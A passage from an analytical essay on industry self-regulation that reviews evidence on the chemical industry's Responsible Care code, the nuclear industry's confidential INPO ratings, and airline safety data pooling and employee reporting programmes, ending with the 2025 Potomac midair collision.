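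The study's instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law required firms to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined, so firms with a large share could meet the code's pollution commitments at little extra cost. The main assumption is that this share is connected with accidents only through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran defend it by arguing that the required equipment burns or absorbs pollutants just before they leave the plant, whereas safety work deals with pressure, heat and machine guards. That is reasonable, but a plant that handles more hazardous chemicals may also run more dangerous processes, and the study's control variables may not fully account for this.

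The size of the effect is hard to believe. The model implies that, without the code, members' plants would have had nearly four times the recorded accident rate of non-members' plants. This would be about 342 accidents at members' plants alone, more than were recorded in the whole sample. The table's two columns are also inconsistent. The modelled rate without the code is 6.70 for process-safety and code-related accidents but only 4.31 for all serious accidents, even though the first group is a subset of the second.

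The result is also statistically uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. Across all plants, the average estimate is 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, and a 95% interval would run from about 4 fewer to 0.4 more. Matching, which compares members' plants with outside plants that have similar measured characteristics, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching can't correct for hidden differences, so it would understate the benefit if members' plants were more dangerous in ways that the data missed. The evidence favours some reduction in accidents during these years, but it doesn't establish a reduction of two-thirds.

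### How accidents could fall while emissions did not

The pollution and accident findings are compatible because companies have different reasons to prevent each kind of harm. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety can improve when senior managers simply give it more attention, and that workers will cooperate because they are the ones at risk. Cutting emissions, however, usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Many of the chemicals in the register were also unregulated at the time, so a company that spent money reducing them might get nothing back.

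Members also appear to have done better where failure was more visible, as one would expect from the moral hazard argument. An explosion that kills a worker brings inspectors and reporters, and the chief executive has to face other members at the association's regional meetings. A plant that releases a little more solvent each year attracts no such attention. The public register listed its emissions under its own name, but readers could not easily tell whether they were high for a plant of its kind. King and Lenox had to adjust for toxicity, size and sector to find out.

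The statistical corrections may also explain part of the difference. An estimate that uses an instrument mostly reflects the firms whose decision to join depended on that instrument. In the accident study, these are mostly firms that joined because the law had already made them cut certain pollutants, while in the pollution study they are largely firms that had belonged to the association for years, some since before the code existed. These may be different kinds of member. Because the accident estimate is so fragile, it remains possible that the code had little effect on either outcome.

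### One firm's accident and other firms' share prices

The association also wanted to protect the industry's shared reputation, and it seems to have succeeded in that. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much an accident at one company hurt other companies' share prices. They searched newspapers for accidents between 1980 and 2000, found 359 and kept 92. They dropped Bhopal as too extreme, along with accidents that injured nobody and those that coincided with other important company news. They tracked the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations.

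The researchers estimated how each firm's shares normally moved with the stock market, then compared that with how the shares moved in the five days after an accident elsewhere. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and the market rises 1% while the share falls 0.1%, the abnormal loss is 1.1%.

| Period | Loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
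| 1980 to Bhopal (December 1984) | about 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the start of the code (1989) | about 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000 | negligible |

Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4%. So in the years after Bhopal, investors punished uninvolved companies almost as heavily as those responsible.

After 1989, other companies lost less from an accident than they would have before the code, mainly when the accident was at a member's plant. But members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies, so companies that stayed out of the association got the same benefit without paying for it.

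The main assumption is that nothing else in the 1990s made investors calmer about accidents at these particular companies. Fading memories of Bhopal are the obvious alternative explanation. Barnett and King tested for this by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and it explained nothing further. When they controlled for general differences between years, accidents at members' plants still did less harm to other companies' share prices. Both tests support the assumption, but large companies may have become better at public relations for reasons unrelated to the code. Accidents explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in the share prices, which is normal for this kind of study.

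Barnett and King think outreach explains the change. Members held plant tours, talked to local officials and helped each other respond to accidents. One city manager, after visiting an Exxon plant, said he no longer had the same fears. However, the study did not measure this communication, and share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than plant safety. King was worried that spillover losses had shrunk even though the pollution results showed that members had not improved. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he warns that such codes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

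That warning came before the accident study. If members did become safer, investors may have had good reason to treat an accident at a member's plant as bad luck rather than a sign of danger across the industry. Either way, the calmer market was bad for self-regulation. After Bhopal, companies had a financial reason to press careless competitors to improve. They had less reason to do so once other firms' accidents stopped hurting their own share prices.

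### What these studies cannot say about honesty

All four studies measure what happened at the plants or in the stock market, so they provide little evidence about whether members told the association the truth. Suppose two companies had equally poor emissions, but one honestly rated its progress on pollution prevention at 2 out of 6 while the other claimed a 6. The two would look the same in these studies. To test honesty, a researcher would have to compare each company's confidential ratings with its public emissions data, and the studies did not use those ratings.

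*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a rough test of openness by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 members' facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the code required members to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to supply what the code required. Many plants were therefore not meeting a duty that any outsider could check by telephone. This is a reason to doubt that they were more careful with ratings that only a consultant saw, although refusing to talk to a campaigner is different from sending false figures to an association.

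The studies also do not isolate the effect of leaving out names. Throughout the period, the federal register listed members' emissions under the names of their plants, so members were not fully hidden even though the association did not name them. The code also lacked penalties and outside checks at the time, and either gap could explain why members did not improve faster. King and Lenox emphasize the missing penalties most. They suggest that a code needs "informed outsiders" who can examine individual companies and punish the bad ones, such as regulators, independent certifiers or the press. The press could do this only if it had figures for individual companies.

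### After certification: no clear improvement

The four studies mostly cover the years before the ACC required outside certification. Li and colleagues examined whether that reform, which took effect from 2005, reduced accidents. They compared the change in accident rates at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same years. For example, if members' accidents had fallen from 1.5 to 1.0 per 100 plants while others' fell from 1.2 to 0.9, they would attribute the extra drop of 0.2 to certification. This comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform.

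Their 2014 paper used 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents overall, fatal accidents or accidents related to the code. The journal version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, reached the same conclusion with 1,136 facilities and 10,315 yearly observations. Serious accidents are rare, however. At the earlier study's accident rate, a sample of that size would contain only about 130, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

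Li and colleagues also applied a model similar to that of the earlier accident study to the years 1995–2010, and the benefit of membership disappeared. They suggest that the code may have helped only its early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. The original estimate may also have been unreliable, and the 2017 appendix to their journal article gives this some support. It reports that firms with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members, whereas the earlier study found that they were more likely to be. The two analyses cover different years and use different control variables, but the reversal still makes this share a weak instrument on which to base a large claim.

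*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on pollution on average. Li and colleagues cited an earlier, more encouraging version of the work in 2014 as evidence that certification had helped where the code was failing, but the published result no longer supports that view.

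If the association began naming companies at about the time it introduced certification, these comparisons cover both changes and show no clear gain from the two together. But they end in 2010 and don't separate the effect of naming companies from that of audits.

### How the industry answered

In the 1990s, the association defended its gentle approach, which a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The antitrust limits on penalties partly excused this approach. By 1998, according to King and Lenox, industry leaders were publicly admitting that the results had been disappointing and that gentle pressure might not be enough.

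The association then changed the programme. Barnett and King report that the code's leadership changed, partly because articles suggested the code had not reduced pollution, and that the new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour. Li and colleagues report that certification was also a response to companies beginning to distance themselves from the code.

The industry also has a fair defence of its record. Its emissions nearly halved while researchers were finding fault with its members, and the pollution studies tested only one of the code's six parts. Members may have improved their emergency planning or their handling of customers' waste, which the emissions register would not show. The association now bases its case on record-low injury rates and falling incident counts. Those figures compare members with their own past and with American manufacturing as a whole, whereas the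 studies compared them with chemical companies that had not joined.

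## Nuclear power: ratings hidden from the public but shown to peers and insurers

Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Researchers therefore can't compare members with non-members, as the studies of Responsible Care did for chemical companies. Universal membership prevents adverse selection, but INPO also has to deal with the weak operators.

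INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and does not publish it. But the chief executives of the other operators learn the grade, and the industry's insurer can read the evaluation behind it. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also has access on agreed terms.

### Founded after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could threaten the future of all the others. Industry officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an island. Afterwards they united against what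 he called "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which recommended a similar institute for offshore oil in 2011, drew on his account.

Nuclear operators share a reputation, as in Lenox's reputation commons, but the stakes are higher, and they pay far more to protect it than chemical companies paid for their early code. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from the industry. Its board is made up of senior executives from the companies it grades. In 2007, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, twelve of the fourteen directors were chief executives, and the board elected INPO's president. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body that depends on the industry's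 money can be impartial.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

The National Commission described how a full inspection worked in 2010, when INPO covered 66 sites with 104 reactors. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week writing up the results. They might then spend another week reviewing the findings with INPO's president. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

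INPO's evaluators observe maintenance work and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. NRC inspectors check whether a plant follows specific federal rules, whereas INPO compares it with standards that often go further. INPO also discourages checklists, because a plant can satisfy every item on a list and still be badly run.

INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes a lighter routine. A team of 18 to 25 still carries out a full peer review, and about two years later a team of at least four visits, with more people if the plant's performance calls for it. Between visits, INPO analyses the plant's monthly data and sends plant managers a summary twice a quarter. The new model reduces the burden on strong plants but relies more on the data to identify them.

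At the end of a visit, the team tells the utility's chief executive the results in person. It often adds subjective comments, which INPO calls "often intuitive", to warn of problems before they affect the plant's performance. Few companies would want such comments in a newspaper, and the comments would be hard to defend in court.

### Who can identify a weak plant

INPO usually holds a conference for chief executives each November. The National Commission reported that INPO's president takes the heads of the utilities (then 26) into a private room and shows them the grade of every site. The head of a company with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, so the other guests can tell which plants did not get one. About 40% of sites then held a 1 and 40% to 50% held a 2, which left roughly seven to ten sites with a 3 or 4.

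The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. It is a mutual company, owned by its policyholders, so when one plant has a costly accident, the other policyholders bear part of the cost. In 2011 NEIL's staff could view the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. According to INPO's newer account, its members have authorised it to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports.

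A company that left INPO would have to tell the insurer NEIL at once and show how it would replace INPO's oversight. No company had left by 2011, but if one had, NEIL's board would probably have discussed ending its cover. INPO can also bypass a chief executive and go to the company's board, and it can suspend a member. Suspension from INPO is therefore a much stronger threat than expulsion from a chemical industry association.

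INPO and the NRC have agreed on limits to what INPO can keep confidential from the NRC. The NRC receives part of the operating data and can observe evaluations if the plant's owner consents. In *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant*, Polich (1991), an NRC engineer, recorded attending one for nearly two weeks. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the utility to report the violation. If the utility does not, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

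| Who | What they can learn about a particular plant |
|---|---|
| The public | No grade or report from INPO, but named indicators from the NRC |
| Chief executives of other operators | The grade of every site |
| Staff at other plants | Operating data for comparison, and lessons from evaluations without the site's name |
| The insurer | Evaluation reports and other data |
| The NRC | Some operating data, access to evaluation reports, and breaches of federal rules |

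The public sometimes learns a plant's grade. In a notice on his union's website, Bradshaw (2021) told workers at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York that INPO rated their site a 2 and that they hoped for a 1.

### What WANO counts and publishes

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) runs a similar system of peer reviews worldwide, and INPO carries out its reviews in the United States. WANO reviews each plant every four years and now also collects data every quarter. By the end of 2025 it was monitoring more than 400 reactors this way, according to NucNet. It tracks about 60 indicators, including leading ones such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* describes how WANO used machine learning to search more than 1,000 past peer reviews for early signs of trouble. WANO also sends each plant a quarterly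 report. This gives plants a reason to submit accurate data, which a published average does not.

The indicators that WANO has long published as industry-wide values are mostly lagging. One counts scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a reactor. A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and the Canadian regulator's data sheet, CNSC's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*, gives the formula:

Scram rate = unplanned automatic scrams while critical × 7,000 / hours critical

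The 7,000 hours represent about a year of operation. A reactor that is critical for 8,400 hours and has one automatic scram scores 0.83. The same reactor would score zero if an operator had shut it down by hand moments before the automatic system would have acted.

Another indicator, the industrial safety accident rate, is calculated per 200,000 hours worked, using the same formula as the American chemical industry's recordable rate. It counts accidents to plant staff that cause death, at least a day away from work or at least a day of restricted duties. The rate at American nuclear plants in 2005 was 0.24, according to The Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Energy Industry Maintains Near-Record Levels of Safety and Operating Performance*. That is about one accident a year for every 417 full-time workers.

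What these figures can show depends on how the plants' results are combined. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* explains that the industry's accident rate pools all plants' accidents and hours, while the scram rate is the mean of the plants' own rates. Most other indicators are medians, which may not change when the worst plant gets worse. The mean, however, can rise sharply because of one plant with few operating hours. Suppose one reactor runs for 8,000 hours without a scram, and another runs for 1,000 hours after a long repair and has one. Their rates per 7,000 hours are 0 and 7, so the mean is 3.5, but pooling their scrams and hours gives 0.78. A reactor that stays shut all year has no critical hours and therefore no scram rate, so a plant that the regulator has closed for bad management can drop out of the indicator when it is performing worst.

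The published trends are mostly favourable. The American Nuclear Society's *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* reports that the yearly number of manual and automatic scrams ranged from 113 down to 62 between 2001 and 2012, and that the decline continued in 2012. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, reports that every INPO and NRC indicator had improved over 20 years. More recently, scrams worsened for a time. INPO says it analysed an "adverse scram trend" in 2024 and traced it to four systems, including feedwater pipes and main transformers. Its public account doesn't give the number of scrams or name the plants.

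### Peach Bottom: early warnings and a late shutdown

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the standard example of INPO's power. The National Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987, but documents from the time describe a different sequence of events. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

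INPO's evaluators found declining performance as early as December 1984 and told the chief executive that supervision and standards were weak. They returned ahead of schedule a year later and gave the plant a 5. Managers were so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. The plant's rating improved to a 4 after the October 1986 evaluation and fell back to a 5 the following September.

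The National Commission says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. Yet Peach Bottom was still operating almost 15 months after its managers learned of their 5, and INPO did not close it. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, without result, and then went to the NRC. Stello (1988), the NRC's executive director, wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the agency confirmed that operators had slept on duty and at times left the control room unattended. The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987.

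In later interviews, staff alleged that essentially every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the preceding months. Pate's chronology does not indicate that INPO knew of this before the NRC did, although INPO's evaluators had visited repeatedly and promised confidentiality. They had seen weak supervision, but apparently nobody told them about the sleeping.

The company was not candid with INPO after the shutdown either. In December 1987 it refused to let INPO read its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate telephoned and insisted. The seven-inch-thick file described worse conduct than managers had admitted to INPO. Keeping reports from the public did not remove the managers' reason to conceal this conduct, because a bad report would still reach the heads of other utilities and the insurer. The possible loss, L in the earlier inequality, was still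 large.

INPO had more influence once the reactors were idle. Pate told a board committee that the recovery plan blamed the plant for failings at headquarters and that its improvements were unlikely to last. He also asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC had already rejected the company's account at a public meeting, and only the NRC could approve a restart, which it did in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million. That sum included the company's share of a record $1.25 million fine.

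Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years. The insurer had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations of the company's plants, but Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer. The regulator, the NRC, was also slow. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 and complained of complacency among the operators, but it acted decisively only nine months later, after a tip from inside the plant.

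### Davis-Besse: corrosion that the evaluations did not stop

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

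The corrosion had taken several years, so INPO would have evaluated the plant while the cavity was growing if it kept roughly to its usual two-year cycle. INPO does not publish its grades, but Davis-Besse cannot have held a 5, because the National Commission reported that INPO last gave that grade in the late 1980s. Either the plant had a good grade because the evaluators missed or misjudged the problem, or it had a poor one and pressure from other chief executives did not get the lid cleaned and inspected in time. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, although the answer would show what INPO needed to fix.

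The NRC's published indicators, which named each plant, also gave no warning about Davis-Besse, and the NRC had regarded its owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. In late 2001 the NRC let the plant postpone an inspection of the nozzles by several weeks. FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and acknowledged that the government could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Employees who deceive a regulator with the power to punish them may also withhold the truth from visiting colleagues. FirstEnergy's employees may also have underestimated the danger themselves, since boric acid deposits on reactor lids were familiar and many engineers had come to see them as harmless.

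In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. In its public account, INPO attributes the visits to "several notable events" and does not name Davis-Besse. The name mattered less to other operators than the lesson about acid leaks, but it matters a good deal to people who live near the plant and to anyone deciding how far to trust INPO.

### Critical Mass: a court accepts the argument for secrecy

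INPO also circulates reports on significant events at plants, and these reports rely on frank comments from employees. It gives copies to the NRC on condition that the agency does not pass them on. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the act's Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information.

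A 1974 precedent allowed the government to withhold such information if releasing it would probably make similar information harder to obtain or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The NRC had the legal power to demand the reports from the plants, so the dispute was about whether disclosure would make the reports less frank. In 1991 three appeal judges asked for testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. That testimony could have been the best evidence yet on the question, but the full court set the decision aside and reheard the case.

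The full court ruled for the NRC, seven to four. Judge Buckley wrote in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it. He treated it as "a matter of common sense" that people would stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidence. The employees' testimony was no longer necessary. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that a company could now make a category of information secret by withholding it for long enough.

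The campaign group also claimed that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered a voluntary system. Buckley did not decide whether that was true, but replied that nothing in the Act requires an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. A regulator could therefore let companies submit information voluntarily even when it had the power to demand it, and the public would lose access to that information.

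The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 1993, as the Department of Justice reported. In 2019, the court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a dispute over payments to food shops. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The court left open whether that promise is necessary. Companies can therefore protect information more easily, even when the law compels them to supply it. However, a 2016 amendment makes withholding information harder, because an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. INPO's reports would very probably still qualify, since INPO restricts their circulation and the NRC accepts them on that condition.

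### Did secrecy or regulation make the plants safer?

INPO's supporters can point to four decades of improvement. The National Commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped, and it credited peer pressure and the frank exchange between plants. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, inspected the plants and fined their owners. Operators had a commercial motive too, because a reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can separate these causes by comparing members with non-members.

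Regulation explains the honest reporting of countable figures better than secrecy does. The NRC publishes indicators for each plant by name, including unplanned scrams, and its inspectors check what the companies submit. Some of the data reach the NRC through INPO. Operators know the public will see their scram figures and still report them accurately enough for regulatory use, so secrecy cannot be what makes those reports honest. A scram is also difficult to hide, because the reactor stops producing power.

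But named indicators cannot explain the whole improvement, because by NEI's account it began in the 1980s, and the NRC introduced its present system in 2000. The NRC's inspections and fines could account for the earlier years, and so could INPO. The two worked separately. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own oversight.

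The case for secrecy is stronger for information that cannot be counted, such as a worker's remark about a careless supervisor or an evaluator's doubts about a chief executive. The record of Peach Bottom suggests that confidentiality encouraged candour more among the evaluators than among the plant's staff. Managers and operators hid a great deal from INPO, but Pate told the company's directors that their plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that their chief executive was responsible. He might have put this more cautiously in a published report.

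## Aviation: airline safety data pooled by a third party

American airlines send safety data in confidence to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE pools the data and shows each airline how it compares with the others. Unlike the heads of nuclear operators, airlines do not see named rivals' results. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds the pool, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, describes MITRE as a trusted third party that reassures operators with privacy concerns.

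*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws lessons for AI governance from aviation safety reporting, among other regimes. But "aviation safety reporting" covers several programmes, most of which collect reports from individual employees rather than companies.

### Reports from staff and data from companies

The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can use it to report anything that worried them. NASA runs the system to protect their confidentiality. Its analysts warn the industry of urgent hazards, remove identifying details and add the reports to a public database that goes back to 1988.

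Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which takes reports from their own employees. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a committee of management, union and FAA representatives decides whether each employee report qualifies and what to correct. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, ATSAP.

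ASIAS is closer to an industry code, because companies choose to join and submit data from their whole operation. Seven airlines joined in 2007, and by 2024 there were more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that members already accounted for 95% of flights by the larger, mostly scheduled airlines. Adverse selection is therefore a small problem among these airlines, but, as in nuclear power, there are hardly any non-members to compare them with.

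### What airlines send to MITRE

Airlines send two main kinds of data. The first is flight-recorder data, collected through a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). If an aircraft descends too steeply before landing, the recorder captures it whether or not the crew mention it. The second is the text of ASAP reports, in which a pilot might explain that a controller's instruction came late. MITRE adds radar, weather and airport data. In 2015 participants agreed to let it combine these sources for each flight.

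Accounts differ on who removes identifying details from the data. In 2013 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that airlines removed crew and company names before sending any data. The NTSB reports that MITRE de-identifies the data it receives. The procedure may have changed when MITRE began combining data by flight, since matching a recorder file to a radar track requires identifying the flight. Either way, MITRE must be able to tell which airline the data came from, because it shows each airline its own results.

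MITRE, which holds the data, needs approval for every analysis from an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. The companies and unions that supply the data therefore have a say in what MITRE studies.

The 2013 audit also found large gaps in the data. ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41% of the larger airlines' flights, partly because some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. Airlines put similar staff reports into different categories, so MITRE had to reclassify them. When MITRE found faulty recorder data, it could only ask the airline to fix the problem.

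### What airlines, the regulator and the public see

Since 2010 airlines have been able to compare their own safety figures with an average for similar airlines. Suppose an airline has 12 unstable approaches per 10,000 landings and similar airlines average 8. The airline learns that its rate is 50% above the average, but not which airline has the lowest rate. MITRE calculates both figures from the data airlines submit, so an airline must submit complete data to get a useful comparison. But the feedback is slow. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear.

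The FAA helps govern ASIAS, but most of its inspectors cannot see the confidential data. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts could access it, mostly for people who worked on ASIAS or on the joint government-industry safety team that uses its results. The DOT Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 216 of the 292 who knew of ASIAS said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight.

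The auditors asked the FAA to give inspectors pooled trends without company names. The agency had earlier promised to do this by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. Congress later pressed the FAA to develop ASIAS faster, and the agency reported its progress to the Senate (FAA, 2020). By 2021 inspectors received some ASIAS information but still no national trends. Because these trends didn't name airlines, withholding them did little to protect any airline.

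Accident investigators have limited access too. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can request ASIAS information only about specific accidents involving U.S. airlines. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the data.

The public learns of the findings indirectly, for example through FAA safety alerts. One in 2014 warned of take-offs with the wing flaps in the wrong position. ASIAS data have also led to changes in flight procedures. At Denver, pilots approaching two parallel runways kept getting collision alerts. ASIAS reports that, after a decade of work on the problem, its analysis led to a new approach in 2022, angled three degrees away from the other runway.

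### Protection from punishment and disclosure

A federal regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, protects accepted ASAP reports from public disclosure. The airline and the FAA cannot base disciplinary action on an accepted report. Controllers have the same protection from discipline under ATSAP, and a separate rule bars the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement.

An FAA representative sits on the committee that reads ASAP reports, so the programme does not depend on hiding events from the regulator. In the earlier inequality, the programme mainly lowers L, the loss from being identified, rather than p, the chance of being identified.

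The committee accepts a report only if the employee files it in time and gives enough detail. Any breach of the rules must be inadvertent and must not involve gross negligence. The programme also excludes events that appear to involve:

- criminal activity;
- alcohol, controlled substances or substance abuse;
- intentional falsification.

A pilot who misreads a display and climbs above the assigned altitude would probably qualify for the programme. A pilot who does so deliberately to save time, or who had been drinking, would not. Few people would want an airline to ignore such conduct, but these limits leave employees little reason to use the programme to admit to the worst behaviour.

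### Whether protection brings in more reports

A practitioner quoted by NBAA says the protection in ASAP encourages pilots and mechanics to take part. ASAP received 16,116 reports related to Reagan National Airport in Washington between February 2020 and October 2024, about 3,400 a year. That total is consistent with the practitioner's view, but it does not show how many reports pilots would have filed without protection.

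Experience at the same airport suggests that protection is not enough by itself. Army helicopter crews who flew nearby told the NTSB that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors, but pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the January 2025 collision. A promise not to punish pilots addresses their fear of the consequences, but research that the NTSB cites found that they also fail to report because it takes effort and they doubt that anything will change.

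Managers can also discourage reporting even when a program formally protects the people who report. Controllers at Reagan filed about 40 ATSAP reports a year and said they were comfortable using the system. But a former quality control specialist at the tower said managers often discouraged staff from reporting when aircraft came too close to each other, because the reports made the tower "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising such problems.

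It is harder to show that more reports lead to fewer accidents. By ASIAS's own account, the fatal accident rate of commercial aviation had already fallen by 83% when the scheme began in 2007, so ASIAS cannot explain that fall, although the older staff programmes may have contributed. The government and industry safety team agreed on 76 safety improvements between 2007 and 2013, but the 2013 audit attributed only five of them to confidential ASIAS data.

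### Why a rising count can be good news

A count of voluntary reports depends on how often something goes wrong and on how often people report it:

Reports = events × share of events reported

Suppose an airline has 200 close calls in a year and its pilots report 20% of them, which makes 40 reports. The next year it has 150 close calls, but pilots trust the programme more and report 40%, which makes 60. Reports have risen by half even though close calls have fallen by a quarter. If close calls instead rose to 300 and pilots reported only 10%, there would be 30 reports, and the airline would look safer despite having more close calls.

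Radar and flight recorders can help to separate the two effects, because their counts don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But someone must first decide how close is too close. Airline pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports a year of close calls with helicopters near Reagan. Radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 give two very different comparisons:

| Airliner and helicopter within | Events per year | Pilots' reports as a share |
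|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | about 26 | about 68% |
| one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | about 4,700 | about 0.4% |

The reports and the radar events cover different periods and may not describe the same encounters, so these shares are only illustrative. Many of the wider encounters were probably routine. The NTSB notes that pilots who can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it have no reason to file a report.

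The Army's figures show how misleading a low count can be. Its database held 24 near-miss reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near Reagan National Airport. Yet military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes close to the airport in the 13 months up to the collision.

### The January 2025 collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. A helicopter at 200 feet over that bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach, and the gap would be smaller farther out over the water.

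Several systems already contained evidence of the danger. The table lists the close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport that the NTSB's investigation found in each system.

| Source | Close calls | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports (ASAP) | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024 | The airlines concerned and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (ATSAP) | 26 from January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
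| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 from March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| NASA's database (ASRS) | 33 from 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Radar | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet, from October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | None | The Army |

Pilots had reported problems that contributed to the collision, such as poor radio communication and helicopters flying too high. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the plane and suggested better separation along the river. But these warnings were easy to miss because only about one in 190 of the ASAP reports about Reagan concerned a close call with a helicopter.

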